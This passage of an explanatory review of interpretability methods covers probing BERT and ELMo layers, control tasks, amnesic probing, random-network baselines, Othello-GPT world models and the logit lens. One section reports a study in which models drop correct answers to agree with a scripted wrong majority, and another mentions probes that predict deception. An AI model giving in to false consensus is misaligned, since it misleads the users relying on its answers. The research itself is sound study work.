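The expected layer is also hard to interpret when a skill is spread across many layers. If each of 24 layers adds the same small gain, the formula gives 12.5, which wrongly suggests that the skill is located in the middle of the network. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argue in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that this happened with the tasks closest to meaning. In the 2019 results, no task had its largest gain later than layer 4, and six of the eight had it at layer 1. The meaning tasks got higher expected layers because their gains shrank slowly through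 the network, not because a late layer specialised in them.

Niu and colleagues tested the order statistically and got different results from the two measures. The expected layer had a correlation of 0.93 with the pipeline order, but the centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. They call the pipeline claim inconclusive at best, since the data fit equally well with grammar and meaning being processed in parallel through all the layers.

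Niu's team also reanalysed a second 2019 study, by Jawahar and colleagues, which had probed the 12-layer BERT on ten tasks and reached a similar conclusion. They compared each task's best layer with its supposed place in the pipeline using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.60 across all ten tasks, but most of that agreement came from two surface tasks, sentence length and which words occur, which peaked at layers 3 and 4. Among the grammar and meaning tasks alone, tau was 0.27. When the team trained a new probe with 20 random seeds, tau was 0.50 for all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface ones.

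One objection to this reanalysis, which Niu and colleagues accept, is that the benchmark counts tense and the number of the subject as "meaning", though many linguists would call them grammar. If the labels are wrong, the failure to separate grammar from meaning is weaker evidence about BERT. The finding that surface information appears in early layers seems well supported either way, but these studies don't establish a split between grammar and meaning.

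The same ten tasks show why it is risky to inspect only the last layer. Probe accuracy peaked before layer 12 on nine of them, mostly between layers 6 and 9, so someone who probed only layer 12 would have underrated BERT on those nine. But the peaks can be very flat. For tense, accuracy at layers 6 and 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to say that tense is located in one layer rather than the other.

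### Control tasks and ELMo's two layers

All of these studies treat a probe's accuracy as a fact about the layer. But a probe also learns from its own training data, and it can do well partly by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag. "Cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4, whatever the sentence. These tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

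$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 that passes word embeddings through two recurrent layers, which process a sentence one word at a time. As a baseline, they ran ELMo's embeddings through a recurrent layer with untrained, random weights. The table gives the linear probes' results in percent. The second and third control scores are calculated by subtraction.

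| Layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead on accuracy but 5.4 points behind on selectivity. The reversal comes almost entirely from the control task, where the probe scores 6.0 points higher on layer 1 ($6.0 - 0.6 = 5.4$). Layer 1 is closer to the input, so the probe can identify the word more easily. This also helps it predict real tags, because many words nearly always have the same tag. Layer 1's small lead in accuracy may therefore reflect easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

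Selectivity doesn't prove that layer 2 is better. Word identity is a legitimate clue to part of speech, and selectivity penalises a layer for making word identity easy to read. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. The reversal also doesn't occur in every test. When they trained probes to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe favoured layer 1 on accuracy (89.7 to 84.5) and narrowly on selectivity (6.7 to 6.2). With a more flexible probe, layer 1 still led on accuracy but again lost on selectivity.

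The design of the probe matters more than the layer. On part of speech in ELMo's layer 1, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3%, barely more than the linear probe. It also scored 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, because either measure alone is easy to game.

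### Finding what the task never needed

A selective probe can still find information that doesn't help the network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present.

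If probes found only what the task required, accuracy should have dropped towards 50%. The probe scored 82.8% on a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence, and 82.9% on the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data with mixed tenses. Results for subject number (singular or plural) were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a network trained on the full data. That is still above chance, and in another experiment, with artificial data, networks encoded a property that was random with respect to the task. The networks were much simpler than BERT, and the automatic filter for tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time,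 so some present-tense sentences probably got through. Even so, with a gap of only 0.1 points, it is unlikely that these networks encoded tense because their task required it.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether BERT uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and measured the damage. They first train a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads a single direction $\hat{w}$ of length one, they delete that direction from every vector:

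$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

The probe can no longer detect the property, but another probe may find it along a different direction, so the team trains a new one on what remains and repeats the removal. They stop when no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the altered vectors. Removing any direction could make these predictions worse, so as a control the team also deletes the same number of random directions.

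The table gives the results, in percent, for input that includes the word BERT has to predict. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of words right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
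| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Deleting the 12-tag version of part of speech lowered accuracy by about 32 points, while the random control lowered it by fewer than 5. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how much BERT's predictions depend on it, though six is a small sample.

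The random control matters most for the grammatical links. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in each vector, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. The drop from 94% to 7% is therefore weak evidence that BERT relies on these links in particular, even though it looks like the most dramatic result in the table.

The result for phrase boundaries has limits too. The team removed them from the last layer, just before BERT predicts a word. Ablation at one layer only tests the computation that follows, and earlier layers may have already used the boundaries, as the team suggests, and left them in the vector. In the setting closest to BERT's training, where the word is masked, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends, slightly more than removing random directions did. The method also deletes only what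 a linear probe can find, so BERT might still have used the property in some nonlinear form.

### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their software, which followed common practice at the time, reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures because it ran a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same test to neural networks by running an inspection method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and checking whether the method still finds something.

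Probes on a BERT with random weights predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive or negative. This is probably because even random weights give each word its own vector, so a probe trained on enough labelled reviews can itself learn that "awful" is a sign of a negative one.

Chance is therefore too low a bar. A better test trains the same probe on many random copies of the network and asks how often they match the real one. With $B$ copies, the p-value is

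$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random copies, the p-value cannot go below 1/101, or about 0.01. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat chance by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers came closer to significance. For part of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies.

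The other layers still carry much of the information, because it is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers, as one would expect in a network where layers add to the residual stream. The comparison measures how much the trained layers contribute beyond that. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M. Its embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training the layers had helped in this case.

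Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large number of features, have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders return features that look interpretable when applied to randomly initialised transformers.

### A small model that never showed the behaviour

Researchers now train similar probes to predict what a model is about to do, including whether it will deceive someone. The prompt itself can reveal the answer, so other comparisons are useful for these probes besides a random network.

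In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 requests that mildly conflicted with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of complying. A probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 which requests would get a clarifying question. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5. In a standard check, the probe also beat all 200 repetitions of the procedure with shuffled labels.

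Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the same prompts and the 70B model's labels. The small model had not produced any of the responses, yet the probe reached 0.72. That is 0.22 above chance, about 60% of the large model's 0.37. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and even a small model represents that. Shuffling the labels could not reveal this, because the ambiguity of the prompts is correlated with the labels.

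The remaining 0.15 is better evidence about the 70B model, but not conclusive. A larger model may represent the same ambiguity in more detail, which would raise the probe's score even if the probe does not detect what the model is about to do.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

The 0.87 is also the best result from twenty layers, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If twelve layers contained no relevant information and a probe on each guessed on 100 yes-or-no questions, each score would have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. If the scores were independent, the best of the twelve would average about 58%. With 800 questions, it would average about 53%.

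In practice the effect can be smaller still, because neighbouring layers hold similar information and so their scores are correlated. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 12 layers in each of 16 open models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, mostly with 800 examples per task. Depending on the task, the best layer's score averaged 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than the score at a layer chosen on other parts of the data. The probes that guided this choice had trained on some of the test words, so the true inflation may be somewhat higher.

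For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.87 at every layer tested from 36 to 76, so picking the best-scoring layer can't explain much of the larger model's lead over the small one.

Choosing the best layer is riskier when the conclusion is about where a skill is located. On a plateau like that one, a little noise can move the peak by dozens of layers while hardly changing its height. On the 12-layer BERT's nearly flat curve for tense, it can move the peak from the middle of the network almost to the end. Reporting only the best layer can also conflate two different processes. When a prompt asked for a word's last letter, Acharya and colleagues found a bump in accuracy at about 10% of depth in models of every size, and a second rise past the halfway point that was much stronger in larger models.

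### Findings that survive their controls

Controls can also show that training taught a model something about grammar when accuracy alone suggests it didn't. On part of speech, ELMo's layer 2 barely beat the untrained layer in accuracy, 96.6% to 96.3%, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher. The probe on layer 2 had less access to word identity and still did as well, so it must have relied on something ELMo had learned from context.

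Acharya's team had a similar experience with counting how often a letter occurs in a word. At first, the probe beat a simple predictor in only 2 of 16 models. That predictor saw only basic facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. It did well because of the examples used. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so length revealed much of the answer. After the team chose words for which length and similar shortcuts no longer helped, the probe beat the simple predictor in 14 of 16 models when the prompt included three sample sentences, and in all 16 when it included none.

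The same team shows how much a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of data. In an early test with about 100 words, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified a word's most frequent letter with 100% accuracy when the same words could appear in training and testing, because it had memorised them. When the team kept the test words separate, accuracy fell to 36%, hardly better than the 31% from always guessing the most common answer, because the probe had too few words to learn from. With a pool of 6,000 words and separate test words, accuracy was 85%, against 26% for guessing.

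Such checks take fairly little compute. Comparing a network with 20 random copies is enough for a p-value below 0.05, and a researcher can shuffle the labels without running the network again. But none of these checks shows that the network uses the information. To show that, the researcher has to intervene on the network.

Jalal-Kamali did this for the clarifying questions. He computed the average difference at layer 40 between prompts that led to a question and prompts that didn't, and added this vector to the residual stream while the model answered 50 prompts he had not used to compute it. Pushing hard one way reduced the share of clarifying questions from 40% to zero, and pushing the other way raised it to 86%. When he removed the direction from all layers, the number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50 on one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 of 50 on the other. Removing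 a random direction left 19 and 23 questions. The direction evidently drives most of the behaviour, but the remaining questions must have had some other source.

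## Networks that hold the right answer inside and still fail

When a language model answers wrongly even though a probe finds the right information inside it, the error is hard to explain because nobody knows exactly which intermediate results the model needed. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by using an artificial game in which a researcher can calculate every intermediate result and every correct prediction.

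### The records game

A board in this game has five slots. Each of four records puts a weight of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9 units into one of the slots. A network reads the records and has to predict the type of the next board.

The forecast depends on two calculations, which Tsiokos calls layers A and B, though they are layers of the task rather than of the network. Layer A adds up the weights in each slot. Layer B uses only the sum in slot 1. A sum of 12 or less makes the board low, 13 to 23 makes it neutral, and 24 or more makes it high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on.

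So the current board is not enough to determine the correct forecast. Suppose one game opens with a slot-1 sum of 8 and another with a sum of 36, and both continue with the same board, whose slot-1 sum is 13. The correct forecasts differ because the switch is off in the first game and on in the second.

Tsiokos trained small recurrent networks on the forecast alone, without giving them the sums. After training, a linear probe read the slot-1 sum correctly on 97–98% of the test boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, which the forecast never needs, accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. Those last figures exaggerate the loss, because the linear probe gave rare and common sums equal weight, which lowers its accuracy. A probe with a hidden layer still read the unneeded sums about 38% of the time. In a version of the game where the forecast could depend on any slot, all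 five sums became readable, with 88–95% accuracy.

### A tiny average error

In ordinary games, the forecasts were very accurate, with an average gap from the correct probabilities of less than 0.0003 bits across 60,000 positions. A forecaster that knows the current board but ignores the history has an average gap of 0.0135 bits. Belrose and colleagues used the same kind of measure for the logit lens's bias.

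Tsiokos then built 576 test histories, each with a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones, and measured the error as total variation. For two forecasts $p$ and $q$, this is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. By this measure, the correct forecasts for the two switch positions are $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14 + 0 + \tfrac14\right) = 0.25$ apart. In all three training runs, the network's largest error on the test histories was between 0.25 and 0.26, so in the worst cases it was about as far off as if it had used the forecast for the wrong switch position.

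Both results can be true because rare failures barely change an average. Forecasting with the wrong switch position adds 0.25 bits of error. A network that did this once in every 1,000 positions and was otherwise perfect would have an average error of 0.00025 bits. Long neutral runs are also rare in ordinary play, since the probability of eight neutral boards in a row is $(1/4)^8$, or about 1 in 65,000.

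Other failures occurred near the cutoffs. In a later experiment, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards and counted those the network treated as the wrong type. The three runs had 58, 328 and 87 such misreads, and 433 of these 473 had a slot-1 sum within one unit of 12 or 24. Yet probes could distinguish a sum of 12 from 13, and 23 from 24, in a related set of networks that still failed the forecasting tests. An inspector who saw only the probe results would have concluded that these networks had learned the one sum they needed.

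### Five separate achievements

Tsiokos splits the claim that a network "knows" the sums into five achievements. Recoverability means a probe can read the sums. Computation means an output trained to give the sums gets them exactly right. Access means the sums reach the part of the network that makes the forecast, and preservation means they survive further training. Reliable prediction requires correct forecasts on constructed cases as well as ordinary ones.

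To separate computing the sums from having access to them, Tsiokos trained networks to output the sums alongside the forecast. In one set of runs, the networks got all five sums right on 79–84% of boards, but the forecasting part did not receive those sums. A further experiment compared networks of this kind with versions whose forecasting part did receive the network's own sums, and with networks given exact sums from outside. The table gives the number of misread boards.

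| Sums supplied to the forecasting part | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learned sums not connected) | 331 | 725 | 637 |
| Learned sums, from a fixed copy | 259 | 69 | 58 |
| Learned sums, still in training | 117 | 43 | 39 |
| Exact sums, as a number | 317 | 121 | 10 |
| Exact sums, with a separate input for each value | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Connecting the learned sums cut misreads by a factor of 1.3 to 17, so lack of access to those sums had caused some of the misreads. The last two rows contain the same exact information in different formats, and the format made a large difference. A plausible reason is that a network that receives a number still has to separate 12 sharply from 13, but Tsiokos did not test this.

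Further training can quickly damage a correct internal computation. Tsiokos took a network that computed every sum exactly and continued training it on the forecast alone. After one update with a standard optimiser, the sums were still exact on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences in the three runs. When the forecast's training signal could not reach the part of the network that computed the sums, they stayed correct on all 1,555 sequences for 200 updates.

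Exact sums did not guarantee reliable prediction either. In the last experiment, three networks received them in the better format. Only one met every criterion, though the other two missed the limit of 0.02 by less than 0.003.

These networks have about 40,000 parameters, and each condition had only three runs, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such gaps are elsewhere. The most direct test of whether the networks use the sums was also inconclusive. In the version of the game that needs all five sums, Tsiokos replaced the part of the internal state that tracked one slot's sum with its counterpart from another board, to see whether the forecast changed accordingly. But 188 to 436 of every 1,024 swaps also changed the sum that a decoder read for some other slot, so the result could not be attributed to one sum. The best evidence about access therefore comes from networks with an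 added connection, where forecasts improve when the connection supplies the sums. How an unmodified network handles the sums remains unknown.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a network that tracks a hidden state comes from Othello, a game on an 8×8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns each square. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from such lists, without showing it the rules or a board. Nonlinear probes recovered the board from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, which is evidence that the model uses the information the probes read.

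Linear probes work too, but only if they label each square from the current player's point of view, as "mine", "theirs" or "empty". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe for black, white and empty reaches 74.5% accuracy, which is worse than the baseline of assuming that every disc keeps the colour it had when placed. With "mine" and "theirs", accuracy is 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. A researcher who tried only black and white would have wrongly reported that the model does not track captured discs.

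### Testing whether the model's world is coherent

In Othello, different openings can lead to the same board, and from then on the same moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this to test a model without access to its activations. They take two move sequences that reach the same board and sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence. The model passes only if it also gives every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second sequence. They call the resulting score compression. A companion test, distinction, checks whether the model treats different boards differently.

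"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" compares two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. Older checks, including board probes, had rated the two about equally. The paper adds a compression test, which measures whether a model allows the same next moves after different sequences that lead to the same position. The model trained on random games scored 0.98, and the championship model scored 0.00.

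Vafa and colleagues also replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones. The model trained on random games still completed a valid game 97% of the time, while the championship model did so 5% of the time. These illegal moves are much harder to explain as a matter of style than the championship model's results with the 1% threshold. A model that learned what strong players do might put a legal but poor move just below 1% after one opening and just above it after another without being confused about the rules.

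Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that even the better model's probability of making an illegal move rises to 7.1% late in the game, although linear probes on its activations accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones.

In the 2024 tests, Vafa and colleagues found a similar split in transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides. The last two columns give the share of routes that were valid, first without detours and then with a random legal turn replacing 10% of the model's choices.

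| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Compression | No detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

A probe of the first model would nearly always recover the taxi's location, showing that the activations encode it. The compression test shows whether anything else affects the model's predictions when only the location and destination should matter. The model will pass the probe test but fail the compression test if an activation encodes the intersection together with the streets that led there, and the model's next turn depends on both.

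The compression test predicts robustness imperfectly, though. The random-walk model failed the test half the time but still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random.

### Learning a new task from the same board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on Othello games relies on the board when it learns something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few examples, and checked whether it predicted the same label for two games that end on the same board. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. On the companion measure, which is higher when the model predicts different labels for different boards, the trained transformer was clearly worse, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

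The trained models tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real one, so it had recovered as much of the board as its original task required.

This is consistent with the probes and the good compression score, because a model can encode the full board and play by the rules while fine-tuning relies on some easier distinction. But the claim that a network "has a model of the board" can hold for predicting legal moves without holding for learning a new task.

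The same study included a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. When it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its outputs implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to the training setup. The original setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe showed that it had learned this only roughly. Transformers did form representations of Newtonian force when they were given continuous coordinates, noisy training inputs and only the latest positions, but with long histories they fitted ellipses instead. The original orbit result is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

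### False examples in the prompt

In ordinary language models, predictions read from the middle layers can be more accurate than the final output. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models text classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In one condition, all the examples' labels were wrong in a consistent way, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped. They then used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer.

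In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy with true examples and with false examples was similar in early layers and diverged at around layer 14. With false examples, the full model averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 datasets. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed out everything after layer 16, the average rose to 47.7%. Zeroing only the late attention heads gave 47.6%, while zeroing only the late MLP blocks gave 38.0%.

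They then used a toy dataset to look for heads that copy labels from earlier examples of the same class. Removing the five strongest from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped.

With its late layers zeroed, GPT-J scores 47.7%, still well below the 65.5% it reaches with true examples, so it would be an overstatement to say that the model computes the right answer and its late layers then override it. The effect also varies widely between models. Zeroing late layers gained 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each score.

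Copying the labels may also not be a failure, since a user who supplies 40 consistently swapped labels may want swapped labels. Halawi and colleagues found that when they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers no longer beat chance with false examples. The middle layers' accuracy had therefore depended on the ordinary meaning of the label words. This result fits a model that suppresses the truth in its late layers and equally well fits one that starts from the usual meaning and then adapts to the prompt.

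### Agents that give in to a majority

A model may also drop a correct answer because other speakers disagree with it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer "Madrid", the model has to work out "Spain", a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted speakers all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. The share of cases in which it switched to their answer ranged from 8% in Qwen3.5-4B to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B. (Questions about birthplaces and universities were more vulnerable than those about capitals.)

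Ni and Zou applied the J-lens just before the second answer and measured how often the middle step was among the top 100 tokens, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated entity. In models that had given in, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama. The trace is faint, since the vocabularies contain at least 128,000 tokens and the difference fell to 0.12 or less when only the top 10 counted.

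The Llama figure rose to 0.25 when the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer from the transcript, so the original result may not show that the model really changed its mind. Another control also shows that a low reading means little. When a coordinator told the models what to state regardless of what they believed, without anyone offering an argument, the middle step almost vanished from the readout in three of the four models. A model that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer. The researchers had first tried to read the answer itself, as a multiple-choice letter, but in 1,000 cases where they knew that the stated letter differed from the model's own, the readout never ranked the model's own letter first.

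High readings are also ambiguous, because the lens can pick up two incompatible premises without showing which one the model would act on. On average, models that adopted the majority's answer also represented the middle step behind it (0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B).

Ni and Zou therefore pushed the residual stream towards the original middle step. At the strength that worked best, the first token of the original answer came back in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated entity. They chose that strength after seeing the results, and the uncertainty ranges for the larger model touch. The push had no effect in Gemma, though the middle step was about as readable there as in Qwen3.6-27B.

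### One injection layer or another

Introspection researchers test whether a model can report on its own internal state. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to the residual stream at one of them. They asked the model which sentence they had altered, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

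The model's accuracy depended on where the vector was added. At layer 0, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. At layer 6, with the same relative strength, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the probe 83.1%. The layer 6 result alone would suggest that the model holds the answer but mostly cannot report it.

The layer-0 setting came from a search for the model's best answers, so it should not be treated as typical. But one good setting is enough to refute a general claim that the model can't do the task. The comparison at layer 6 was also uneven, because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials and the model saw no examples.

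### Should readable knowledge count as competence?

One reason to count a right answer held inside the network as competence is that a small change can sometimes bring it out. One extra connection removed most of the misreads in the records game, and OLMo needed no change to its weights. Looking only at a model's current answers would therefore underrate what it could do after a new prompt or further training. This matters most when the ability is dangerous and the developer has only trained the model not to show it.

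A probe can read information from a model's internals long before the model can use it. With the vector at layer 0, Rubin and colleagues found that a probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in OLMo before any training. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a small fraction of the total, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. Judging competence by the probe would have rated the model almost perfect at a task it could not do. Similarly, the list of records in Tsiokos's game contains every sum, in the sense that anyone can add up the weights.

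In practice, a user also has to know which readout to trust. Ni and Zou let three copies of a model debate freely and compared a vote on their stated answers with a vote on the answers that the J-lens ranked highest. After the first round, the stated vote was more accurate in all four models, for example 76% to 71% in Qwen3.5-4B. Similarly, stopping GPT-J early loses 1.5 points when the examples in the prompt are true, so a user would need to know in advance whether they are.

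A weaker kind of readout avoids this problem. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internals of six models to predict whether an answer was correct. The classifiers were right about 75% of the time, and usually did better than the model's own stated confidence. Their predictions help a user decide when to doubt an answer, but a model can show signs of being wrong without holding the right answer.

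Whether knowledge that can be read from a model's internals should count depends on the decision. It should not count for someone who wants to rely on the model, because the taxi models could locate the car and still failed after a few detours. For someone who wants to know what a model might be made to do, it should count more if a smaller change releases it. The effect of that change should be compared with that of an equally large change in an irrelevant direction. By that standard, the evidence is good for Qwen3.5-4B, weaker for Qwen3.6-27B and so far absent for Gemma, although the premise was just as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model.

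## Judging a model by single neurons, attention heads or layers

Language models can now inspect other networks, and they make some of the same mistakes that people do. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run them. One classifier told cats from dogs. It reduces each image to a grid with four rows, and each of the 78 units in its last hidden layer then combines evidence from the whole grid. Claude worked through 10 units by hand and estimated how much evidence about the class came from each row. Ahmed then calculated each row's share for all 78 units.

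| Row of the image | 10 sampled units | All 78 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0.33 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.107 |
| 4 (bottom) | 0.16 | 0.092 |

In the sample, the evidence falls steadily from the top row to the bottom, from which Claude argued that the network detects heads and ears. Across all 78 units, the evidence peaks in the second row, and the top row is barely ahead of the third. Because the two columns may use different scales, comparing shares is safer. The four rows account for 33, 28, 23 and 16% of the total in the sample, but 24, 32, 24 and 20% in the full set. Claude still guessed correctly, with 35% confidence, that the images showed cats and dogs, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the explanation behind it is sound.

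Small samples can also work. On a classifier of satellite images, Claude used only 10 to 18 of 78 units to work out which outputs certain features favoured, and three of its four claims held when Ahmed recomputed them from all the units. (It then called one of those outputs "frog". The images were of trees.)

A small sample is riskier when the inspector wants to show that something is absent. Suppose that 3 of the 78 units carry some behaviour. A random sample of 10 leaves out 68, and the chance that it misses all three is

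$$\frac{68}{78}\cdot\frac{67}{77}\cdot\frac{66}{76}\approx 0.66.$$

Examining every unit removes this error but doesn't help if the method used on each unit is misleading. The standard methods can mislead in several ways.

### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron does by running many texts through the network and reading the ones that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with four collections of sentences. The neurons they studied are the 768 numbers in the final-layer vector for the extra token that BERT adds at the start of each text.

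The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and described a historical event, and the sentences from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. An inspector who had only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron represented a single concept.

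The team then showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and 82% of those that came from random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences therefore doesn't show that the neuron is a special unit. The patterns also depended on which of the four collections the sentences came from, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across them.

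This happens mostly because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. If one sorts a collection along any direction, the top ten sentences tend to come from the same neighbourhood and so resemble each other. Suppose each vector has two numbers and the neuron is the first. Questions about songs might lie near $(9,5)$ and sentences about battles near $(9,-5)$. Each group comes top in its own collection with an activation of about 9, but the groups differ in the second number, which the inspector never looked at.

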